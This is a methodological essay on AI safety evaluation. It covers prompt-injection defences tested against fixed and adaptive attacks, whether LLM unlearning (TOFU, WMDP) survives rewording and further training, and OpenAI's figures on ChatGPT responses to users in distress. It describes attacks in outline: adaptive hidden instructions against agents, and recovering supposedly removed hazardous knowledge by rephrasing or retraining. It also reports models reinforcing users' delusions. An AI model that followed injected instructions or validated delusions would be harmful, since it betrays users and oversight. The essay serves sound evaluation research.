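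He and colleagues tested seven existing defences on two small open models. They used five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones, which revised the hidden instructions in response to the defended agent's behaviour. For each defence, they took the highest success rate in each group of attacks. Averaged over the seven defences, this rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama 3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

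Adaptive attacks also did better against the undefended models, so the rise of 20.1 points is not the amount by which fixed attacks inflated the defences' effect. The table's baseline is the highest attack success rate on each undefended model.

| Model | Attacks | Undefended | Average of seven defences | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 46.2% | 21.7% | 24.5 points | 53% |
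| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 57.5% | 41.8% | 15.7 points | 27% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Fixed | 30.5% | 12.4% | 18.1 points | 59% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Adaptive | 35.0% | 23.9% | 11.1 points | 32% |

On both models, the relative reduction is roughly twice as large with fixed attacks. Mixing the two tests would instead understate the defences' effect. On Qwen, comparing the defended rate of 41.8% under adaptive attack with the undefended rate of 46.2% under fixed attack would suggest that the defences removed only 10% of successful attacks, while the matched comparison gives 27%.

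The defences differed widely around this average. PIGuard, a classifier that screens retrieved text, reduced the highest success rate on Qwen by 88% with fixed attacks but by only 13% with adaptive ones. On Llama, the reduction fell from 90% to zero. Sandwiching, which puts trusted reminders around the retrieved text, reduced the highest success rate on Qwen by 45% with fixed attacks and 52% with adaptive ones. A developer who compared the two using only fixed attacks would pick PIGuard, although sandwiching worked much better against adaptive attacks.

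He and colleagues ran this comparison partly to motivate their own defence, RETA, which they trained on a wide variety of generated attacks. On Qwen, its reduction was 93% with fixed attacks and 87% with adaptive ones, so testing on fixed attacks doesn't inflate every defence's results to the same degree.

The fixed and adaptive tests also used different cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He et al. tried them on only 40 cases per model, compared with 420 for the fixed attacks. They chose the 40 from cases in which at least one simpler fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Some of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8% may therefore come from easier targets instead of better attacks. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two causes.

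Choosing cases where the undefended model failed also tends to favour the defences, so the 27% and 32% could still be too high. With 40 cases, each case changes a success rate by 2.5 points, so small differences between defences mean little. But PIGuard's rise from 5.7% to 50% on Qwen is much too large to be explained by a few cases.

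## Unlearning judged by the questions the original model could answer

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model so that no rewording of a prompt can bring it back, whereas a jailbreak defence guards knowledge the model still has. Developers want to remove knowledge mainly because people may have a legal right to have their personal data deleted, and because some knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon, could help someone do great harm.

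The surest way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs* that this is far too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Most unlearning methods train the finished model further instead. A tester then asks questions that the original model could answer and counts how many the unlearned model still gets right. A wrong answer may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the question's wording failed to elicit it.

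### Four reference points

Suppose an unlearned model answers 31% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. A paper can compare that score with any of four other scores. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reference point | Its accuracy | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 64% | How far accuracy fell on these questions (33 points) |
| A model retrained without the data | 38% | Whether the unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the data (it scores 7 points too low) |
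| Random guessing | 25% | How much knowledge the questions still bring out (6 points above chance) |
| The original model, told to withhold the answers | 35% | What changing the weights adds to a simple instruction (4 points) |

The 33-point fall is the elicitation baseline minus the unlearned model's score. It makes the method look more effective than the other figures do, but it doesn't show that the method did anything an instruction couldn't have done.

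The natural target for a deletion request is the score of a model retrained without the data. That score can be above chance because the retrained model can work out some answers from related knowledge. A lower score suggests that the unlearning method damaged related knowledge or taught the model to avoid the subject, not that it removed the data more thoroughly. For hazardous knowledge, a lower score is usually welcome, so chance is the more natural target.

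### TOFU and its retrained model

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made it practical to train the retrained model by using invented data. It trained small models on 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4, 20 about each of 200 fictional authors. An unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The reference is a model trained only on the other authors.

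The measured effect of unlearning depends heavily on the reference score. One of TOFU's measures is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.985 after training on TOFU's fictitious authors, up from 0.364 before. Returning it exactly to its earlier state would reduce the score by only 63%. A method that drove the score to zero could report a 100% reduction, but it would leave the model less able to answer than it was before that training.

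TOFU's main measure, called forget quality, therefore compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The ratio is low when the model favours the correct answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of this ratio. Forget quality is the p-value of the test, the chance of a gap at least that large if the two distributions were really the same. A high value is good, because it means that the test could not tell the two models apart.

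On the 1% set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. On the larger sets, some methods scored well, but only by making the model unusable. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set.

A p-value also depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions in the 1% set, the gap must exceed about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. With the 400 questions in the 10% set, a gap of about 10 points is enough.

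This affects *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which compares six methods on Llama 3.2 3B. NPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers, scored 0.919 for forget quality on the 1% set. ICUL, which only adds examples to the prompt, scored 0.088 on the 5% set. These scores are p-values, and working backwards from them gives the same gap of 12.5 points for both methods.

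Gupta and colleagues also describe two prompt-based methods as collapsing when there is more to forget. For one of them, SPUL, forget quality fell from 0.266 to 0.006 and then to about 0.001 as the set grew. But the gaps behind those values are 22.5, 17 and roughly 14 points, so SPUL moved closer to the retrained model while the test became more sensitive. It is still fair to compare methods on a set of the same size. On the 10% set, NPO scored 0.942 and ICUL 0.006, so NPO imitated the retrained model better.

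### Scores that count shared words

ROUGE is also a problem because it measures wording rather than facts. The correct answer to one TOFU question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction." An otherwise identical answer with "romance" instead of "historical fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.80, despite getting the sentence's only fact wrong. This probably partly explains why a model that has never seen the authors in TOFU's questions scores well above zero.

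The opposite error makes unlearning look better than it is. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model which language one of the invented authors writes in. After unlearning with NPO, it correctly replied "She mainly writes in English," but ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the original answer was longer and worded differently. Another method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training on the unwanted text. It left a model that repeated the word "always" and scored zero, the best possible result.

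Li, Wang and colleagues argue that such rewordings are a predictable result of the training. A model's probabilities for all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability of others, and the most likely of these tend to be paraphrases. If they are right, a score based on the original sentence is worst at detecting the failure this kind of training tends to cause.

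*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements of 360 answers and found that the two agreed poorly. The judgements of a language model that was given the question and the correct answer matched the human judgements almost perfectly.

TOFU's forget quality is still partly subject to this problem. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which can result in a high forget quality. They therefore always report forget quality next to a measure of how useful the model still is.

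### WMDP and the 25% floor

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, since the answer is a letter. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 of them on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but safe to publish. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

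The paper also introduced CUT, an unlearning method that shifts the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a model told it is a novice, while penalising any change on ordinary text. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points for Zephyr-7B and 3.9 points for Yi-34B. The table shows the main results, which are now mostly of historical interest.

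| Model and subject | Original | After CUT | Relative reduction | Share of above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 55% | 89% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 42% | 100% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 76.3% | 30.9% | 60% | 88% |
| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 45.8% | 29.2% | 36% | 80% |

The last column is the more meaningful one. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so

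k = (accuracy − 25%) / 75%.

By this formula, Zephyr could answer 54% of the biology questions without guessing before CUT and about 6% after it. An ordinary relative reduction in score understates the effect, because a model that only guesses is still expected to score 25%.

However, the estimate of k covers only the knowledge that one form of question elicits. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model's score on plain questions falls from 64% to 31% after unlearning. Its margin above chance falls from 39 points to 6, so unlearning seems to have removed 85% of that margin. Then a tester rewords the questions, and the unlearned model scores 45%.

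| Questions | Original | Unlearned | Absolute reduction | Share of above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64% | 31% | 33 points | 85% |
| Reworded for the unlearned model only | 64% | 45% | 19 points | 49% |
| Reworded for both models | 58% | 45% | 13 points | 39% |

The last row matters because rewording can change the original model's score too. If the new questions are harder to understand, the original model's score falls to about 58%, and the unlearning has removed even less than the second row suggests. If a tester tries many rewordings and counts any success, the original model's score rises instead. Singh, Müller and colleagues found that the original model's accuracy on a set of little-known historical facts rose by 31 points, to 76%, when they counted a fact as remembered if any of many versions of the question brought it out.

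Li, Pan and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right answers. An automated attack also failed to extract answers, but it was tried on only one question from each of the two subjects. The team's accuracy figures all come from a single question format, and researchers still rely on that measure. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), for example, judges forgetting by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

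### Rewording the WMDP questions

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B on the WMDP questions after unlearning with LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, or RMU, a relative of CUT that pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction. They translated or rephrased the questions, or put five answered questions on another subject in front of them, and reported the accuracy of whichever version scored highest.

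Their headline result is that such changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. That figure comes from Llama's cybersecurity score after LLMU, which rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. Both scores are worse than guessing, and the percentage increase is so large because the starting score was almost zero.

A model can score below 25% here because Doshi and Stickland counted unanswered questions as wrong. They also trained most of their unlearned models until accuracy on plain questions fell below 20%. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed would score about 25%, too high to meet that threshold, so the rule favoured models that had stopped answering.

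We can put the biology results on the same scale as the original WMDP scores by assuming a 25% chance of guessing each unanswered question correctly. The last two columns show how much of the above-chance accuracy then seems to be lost.

| Model and method | Original | Unlearned, plain | Unlearned, best rewording | Removed, plain | Removed, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 72% | 85% |
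| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 96% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 96% | 92% |

Most of the recovery disappears when scoring is limited to questions the original model could answer. Rewording the questions doubled Zephyr's score after RMU, for example, but mainly because the model answered 91% of the reworded questions and only 37% of the plain ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39% to 32%, so rewording mostly got it to guess. Llama with LLMU was the only case where rewording clearly revealed knowledge that the plain questions had missed.

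The credit for guessing assumes that a model lacks the knowledge to answer the questions it leaves unanswered, which may be wrong. On the few plain questions that Llama answered after LLMU, it was right 59% of the time. If it could have answered the others equally well, LLMU removed very little knowledge.

Another of Doshi and Stickland's tests supports this more pessimistic reading. They trained the unlearned models a little further on general web text, and all four came within 2 points of the original biology accuracy. They hadn't chosen that text to teach biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Accuracy on both the plain and the reworded questions had therefore greatly overstated how much knowledge was removed.

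### An audit with selected questions

*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests six unlearning methods with five ways of re-asking the questions, such as telling the model to play an obedient assistant or adding related examples. It scores short answers with ROUGE, which is less misleading for them than for full sentences. The results varied greatly across three sets of questions.

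| Questions | Model and method | Original | Unlearned, plain | Unlearned, best re-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama 2 7B, published unlearned version | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 |
| Famous people | Llama 3 8B, trained to refuse questions about 30 people | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 |
| TOFU, 5% set | Llama 2 7B, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.304 |

Refusal training failed completely once the tester asked in another way, but the TOFU result barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that TOFU is easier because the method gets the exact questions and answers it has to remove. Knowledge of a famous person comes from many documents that the developer can't list.

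The Harry Potter baseline uses only questions on which the original and unlearned models disagreed. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions and discarded those that both models got right or both got wrong, which left 35. If the original model knew 100 answers and the unlearned model missed 35 of them, this procedure would keep only those 35, and a loss of 35% would look like a loss of 100%. The recovery from 0.568 to 0.779 is also hard to interpret, because the unlearned model may have missed some of the kept questions by chance in one wording. Regression to the mean would improve its score on those under almost any other wording.

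For TOFU, removing the questions that the original model got wrong left 80 of 200. This helps because, as Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a model may barely know some of the facts it is supposed to forget, and ignoring this can inflate the estimated effect. If the original model knows 70 of 100 facts and the unlearned model knows only 20 of those, counting every wrong answer as forgotten gives 80%, when the model actually forgot 50 of the 70 facts it knew, or 71%. But the filter also keeps questions that the original model got right by luck, so that model has to be run again on the remaining questions to get its baseline.

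Chen and colleagues also drew 50 varied answers to each question. On the Harry Potter questions, unlearning cut the average score by 50%, from 0.865 to 0.434, but the best score among the 50 answers fell by only 6%, from 1.000 to 0.944. On the TOFU questions in the table, NPO cut the average by 53% and the best of 50 by 45%, so most of that effect remains after repeated tries.

### Plain and adversarial questions in 2026

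Gupta and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about TOFU. They tested four weight-changing methods on the 40 questions in the 1% set. A second language model wrote adversarial versions of each question in eight styles and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

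| Method | Forget quality, plain questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Compared with the original model, the relative reduction ranges from 4% to 17%, although the first three methods looked nearly perfect on plain questions.

The forget quality column compares each model with a retrained one, but the attack success column compares it only with the original model. A retrained model might also do badly under these attacks. The judge's scores correlated closely with ROUGE (0.92), and in the original TOFU tests a model that had never seen the authors averaged a ROUGE of 0.36. A threshold of 0.2 could therefore count many uninformed answers as leaks.

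In the paper's example, a model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti after unlearning with SimNPO. The model may have retained this fact, but anyone could guess it from the surname.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a retrained model would give "successful" answers to 70% of the same attacks. NPO would then have removed 84% of what there was to remove, and RMU 18%. If the retrained model's rate were 10%, the figures would be 19% and 4%. The conclusion therefore depends on the retrained model's actual rate, which should be easy to measure because TOFU was designed to make retrained models available.

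The judge is another weak point. One person checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak.

Gupta and colleagues contrast these results with plain questions translated into seven languages, only 2.95% of which produced a leak. They caution that the two percentages aren't equivalent, because the second counts responses with a ROUGE above 0.3. This measure may also miss leaks in some languages. The rate was 10% in German, about 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If a model answers in the language of the question, a correct answer in Arabic script shares almost no words with an English reference. The original model's rate on the same translations would show how much of the low figure is due to the scoring.

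The large gap between this study's results and those of the audit by Chen and colleagues could come from the revised attacks, the lenient threshold or the different models. Neither study establishes how much TOFU knowledge remains, but both indicate that plain questions alone aren't enough to find out.

Even a varied set of direct questions can miss knowledge that follows from other facts. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model can still state that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can work out the missing fact.

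### Compared with a simple instruction

The fourth reference point, unlearning without changing the weights, shows whether changing them was worthwhile. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, showed that prompting and filtering can match the unlearning results of further training. They recommend that researchers test these lightweight alternatives too, but don't present them as a general solution.

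One of their filters is a second language model that checks whether an answer concerns a subject on a forbidden list. *ICCU* (2026) uses a version that instead checks the question for the names of the authors to be forgotten. TOFU suits this filter unusually well because Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question.

A filter removes nothing from the model, so if it does as well as an unlearning method on some test, that test can't show that the method removed anything. Thaker and colleagues therefore call for measures that distinguish unlearning from filtering.

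Harder questions are one way to distinguish a model that has only learned to refuse from one that has changed more deeply. Singh, Müller and colleagues tested several methods on questions about famous people, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed all of many rewordings. Under this rule, the original model, Phi-3 Mini, answered 78.6% of the direct questions. Adding examples to the prompt lowered that only to 67.9%, and training the model to refuse lowered it to 74.8%. Their own method, JensUn, lowered it to 6.1%. A filter outside the model might still do well, since most rewordings of a question about a person contain the person's name.

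### A method that held up

JensUn also trains the model to give a fixed reply, "No idea", but uses a loss function that barely changes the model at first. The usual loss changes the model most at the start of training, when that reply is still very unlikely, and these large early changes damage the model's other abilities. With JensUn, the developer can train for longer without ruining the model.

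On the set of little-known historical facts, the unlearning method reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 76% to 0%, again counting a question as answered if the model got any rewording of it right. None of the test rewordings were used in training. Accuracy on related facts that the model should have kept fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and a judge rated the model's general answers about as good as the original's.

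Singh, Müller and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on other material, as Doshi and Stickland had done.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training on unrelated data | After further training on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

In the first column alone, GradDiff and KL-Div look as good as JensUn, and RMU looks worst. After further training, RMU is clearly better than GradDiff and KL-Div. The JensUn result in the table needed twice the usual amount of unlearning. With the usual amount, accuracy returned to 23% after further training on related facts.

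This is the best evidence here that unlearning can survive stronger tests, but its scope is small. The test had 100 English questions to forget, on five historical topics, and the largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters. Forgetting also became harder as the task grew. When the researchers doubled the number of famous people from 10 to 20, accuracy on the direct questions rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. They did not test hazardous knowledge, which may be more closely tied to ordinary science.

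### When suppression may be enough

A developer may reply that it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is still in the weights as long as users can't get it out. Li, Pan and colleagues make a version of this argument for models that people can reach only through a company's servers. Attackers can see these models' outputs but not their internal activity, so the researchers regard accuracy on questions as a measure of the main risk. The company can also add filters and give the original model to approved researchers who need it.

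That is a reasonable defence of suppression, but it doesn't justify testing with only one form of question. Users can rephrase, so a test with wording chosen in advance can overstate how well suppression works, just as fixed attacks can overstate the strength of a jailbreak defence. The company would also have to control any service that lets customers train the model further, since Doshi and Stickland's results suggest that even harmless training data could undo the suppression.

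The argument doesn't work for a model that anyone can download and retrain, and it is weak for deletion requests. Maini and colleagues left prompt-based unlearning out of TOFU because hiding a person's data behind an instruction gives them no real privacy.

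## One ChatGPT update with several reported effects

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measurements of the improvement in each of three areas. The areas are psychosis and mania (including isolated delusions), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. Emotional reliance means an attachment to ChatGPT that crowds out a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The table shows the relative reduction in failures, with the failure rates in brackets where we can calculate them from OpenAI's figures.

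| Measurement | Older model | Judge | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | GPT-5, August version | Language model | 89% (73% to 8%) | 61% (23% to 9%) | 94% (50% to 3%) |
| Production traffic | GPT-5, August version | Not stated | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 39% | 52% | 42% |

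OpenAI reports the automated test results as rates of compliance with its desired behaviour, which rose from 27% to 92%, from 77% to 91% and from 50% to 97% in the three areas tested. Its headline figure, a 65% to 80% reduction in bad responses, comes from the traffic estimates. This choice was fairly cautious, since the tests would have supported a larger reduction in two of the three areas.

### What each figure compares

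The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default in August, so their ratings don't measure the effect of the October update. Suppose GPT-4o gave 40 bad responses to 100 prompts and the October model gave 24, a reduction of 40%. The update itself removed 20% of bad responses if the August model gave 30, but 60% if it gave 60. Either is possible, because OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August model did worse than GPT-4o in several areas of a hard safety test and better in others.

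The clinicians reviewed about 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Such disagreement can shrink a measured effect. If each clinician independently misjudged 15% of both acceptable and unacceptable responses, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in failures from 50% to 10% would then look like a fall from 50% to 22%, so an 80% reduction would appear as 56%. Some of the disagreement was presumably about what a good response is, and no correction can remove that part.

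The traffic estimates don't all cover the same mitigation. For psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance, OpenAI attributes the reduction to the model update. For self-harm, it describes a 65% reduction observed while it was rolling out "additional safeguards and the improved model". It had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The new model may therefore account for only part of that 65%.

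The traffic estimates may also use a stricter standard for failure than the test scores. The estimates count responses that "do not fully comply" with the desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the test scores as the share of responses that OpenAI's policies don't disallow. A response could be allowed and still fall short of the desired behaviour.

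### How OpenAI chose the test conversations

Each automated test in the main report used more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI says it "adversarially selected" them because they were likely to draw bad responses, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

According to the addendum, OpenAI built two new test sets, one for mental health (the psychosis and mania area) and one for emotional reliance, around cases that its existing models were handling poorly. The August model was released before these sets existed, so OpenAI scored it on them afterwards. OpenAI doesn't name the models whose failures it used, but the August model is an obvious candidate because it was the default at the time.

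Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added that the test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models. A test might start with a conversation in which ChatGPT has already agreed several times that aircraft are stealing the user's thoughts, and then have the model under test write the next reply. A model that tends to stay consistent with its apparent earlier replies will do badly.

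The self-harm figure is harder to trace. On the addendum's two older self-harm tests, compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. Failures fell by 47% and 44% in relative terms, less than the 61% reduction in the main report. The main report's starting score of 77% is lower than the starting score on either older test, so it can't be an average of the two, and OpenAI doesn't explain where it comes from.

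The tests show a larger effect than traffic does only in the two areas with new test sets. For psychosis and mania, 11% of the original failures remained on the test and 35% in traffic. For emotional reliance, 6% remained on the test and about 20% in traffic. In both areas, the remaining share was roughly three times as large in traffic as on the test. For self-harm, the shares were close, at 39% on the test and 35% in traffic.

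### Whether regression to the mean explains the gap

One would expect this pattern if choosing the August model's failures had made that model look unusually bad. As in the earlier Beta example, the bias could come partly from luck, which a rerun would remove, and partly from weaknesses specific to the August model.

Chance probably explains little of the reported effect. The August model's baseline compliance was 27%, but it would have been 0% if OpenAI had kept only that model's failures and reused the same responses as the baseline. OpenAI also published a second set of scores for both models in November.

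| Test | August model, first scores | October model, first scores | Reduction in failures | August model, November scores | October model, November scores | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 25.1% | 94.4% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | 68.8% | 98.6% | 96% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0% |
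| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

On mental health, the August model did slightly worse the second time, so an unlucky first score can't explain the large effect. On emotional reliance, both models' failures fell by a similar proportion, from 49.3% to 31.2% for the August model and from 2.4% to 1.4% for the October model. The August model's drop could be regression to the mean, but OpenAI may also have changed the test or the grader in between, since it had warned that the new evaluations might evolve. The absolute reduction between the two models shrank from 47 points to 30, while the relative reduction barely changed.

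The self-harm scores were less stable. In November, the update's effect disappeared on the intent test but grew on the instructions test. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations these tests contain or give margins of error, so the changes could be noise.

Weak spots specific to the August model are harder to rule out. GPT-5.1 Thinking came out after OpenAI had built the new sets, so it probably didn't supply the failures. It still failed 32% of the mental health conversations, which suggests they are hard for language models generally. But the August model failed 75% of them, and some of the difference could come from the selection. The October model is an update of the August one and probably shares many of its weak spots, which would limit the bias. A better check would be to test a model of similar quality that had neither supplied failures nor received the new training, but OpenAI reported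 no such comparison.

The severity of the conversations doesn't easily explain the gap either. The toxicity filter tested by Welbl and colleagues cut the odds of failure by about the same factor on all prompts, so its relative effect was smaller on harder ones. On OpenAI's mental health test, the odds of failure fell 31-fold. If failures are rare in traffic, the same change in odds there would remove about 97% of them, far more than the reported 65%. On the self-harm test, the odds fell threefold, which would remove about 67% of failures where they are rare. That is close to the traffic estimate of 65%, but the match may be a coincidence because the traffic figure also reflects extra safeguards.

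The update may work best on conversations like those in the new tests. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model what a good response is and to track its performance. Training aimed at the failures a test was designed to detect should reduce failures more on that test than in traffic, where the failures are more varied.

False positives could also shrink the reductions estimated from traffic. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false positives to find enough unsafe conversations. If there had been 37 false positives for every 100 real failures before the update, and the same number after it, a true reduction of 89% would have appeared as 65%. That would account for the whole gap in psychosis and mania without any bias in the test.

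The evidence therefore doesn't show how much the selection inflated the relative effect, but it makes it unlikely that the update did nothing. An outside evaluation also supports the general direction of the reported effects. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported on simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. The evaluation covers several developers and many changes, so it can't show what the October update contributed.

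### The effect across all messages

OpenAI reports only the relative change in how often ChatGPT gave bad responses in traffic, not the rates before and after the update. It also estimates how common the relevant conversations are, which limits how large the absolute effect could be.

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Most failures the update could prevent, per million messages |
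|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65 |
| Self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 325 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 240 |

A share of 0.01% is 100 messages per million. If ChatGPT had responded badly to all 100, a 65% reduction would have prevented 65 failures. If it had responded badly to 10, the reduction would have prevented between six and seven. The largest possible reduction is therefore 0.0065 percentage points. The reduction on the automated test was 65 percentage points, which is 10,000 times as large.

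The ceiling is only as accurate as the estimated share of messages, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. The estimates omit relevant messages that its system missed and bad replies to messages that showed no sign of distress. Later figures suggest that the true numbers could be higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are higher than the 0.01% of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, even though the newer figures count only failures. OpenAI may have changed its definitions or detection methods since then.

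A tiny share of messages can still involve many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the estimates to roughly 800 million weekly users and calculated that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania. A bad response to one of them could do serious harm, so a reduction of a few thousandths of a percentage point may be well worthwhile.

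### Why OpenAI tests on hard conversations

OpenAI says it uses such difficult tests because relevant conversations are too rare for measurements of ordinary use to be reliable by themselves, and because an easy test stops being informative once models score close to 100%.

A sample-size calculation shows how serious the first problem is. If ChatGPT responded badly to every message that showed signs of psychosis or mania, and to no others, it would fail on 1 message in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no failures about 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An 80% chance of detecting a 65% reduction at the 5% significance level would require about 250,000 responses from each model. With a baseline failure rate of 73%, detecting the same relative reduction requires only about 14 responses from each model.

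Searching traffic for the relevant messages first would reduce the number of responses to grade, but it would produce the false alarms that OpenAI describes. If 100 of a million messages are relevant, a detector that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 99 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones, so roughly 91% of the flagged messages would be false alarms. A small change in the detector could alter the estimated failure rate more than a real change in the model would.

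OpenAI had already encountered the second problem in August 2025, when it wrote that its recent models scored nearly perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. It planned to stop publishing that test and instead report a harder set, Production Benchmarks. It later added the two new sets from October to Production Benchmarks.

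These are good reasons to use hard conversations to find weaknesses and to check whether a new model has fixed them. With more than 1,000 conversations, the margin of error on each score is about 2 or 3 percentage points. But that margin applies to the chosen conversations and doesn't measure how well the results predict real use.

### How later system cards describe the tests

OpenAI's description of the Production Benchmarks has become clearer. In August 2025, OpenAI called the conversations "representative of production data", which a reader could easily take to mean typical conversations. By November, it was calling them representative of "challenging examples from production data". It also extended its October explanation to the whole collection, saying that the tests target cases its models handle poorly.

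The new sets soon became too easy as well. The October model already complied in 97.6% of the emotional reliance conversations. By April 2026, the main table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) no longer included the mental health and emotional reliance sets. OpenAI instead tested these areas with simulated users, who react to what the model writes, and said this was especially helpful where earlier tests had become saturated.

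Scores on the simulated conversations can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores, because the 2025 tests graded only the final response and the new ones grade every response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updates released that August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 98.1% of its responses on mental health. At that rate, if each conversation had 20 responses and failures were independent, about 32% of conversations would contain at least one failure. The card repeats the warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

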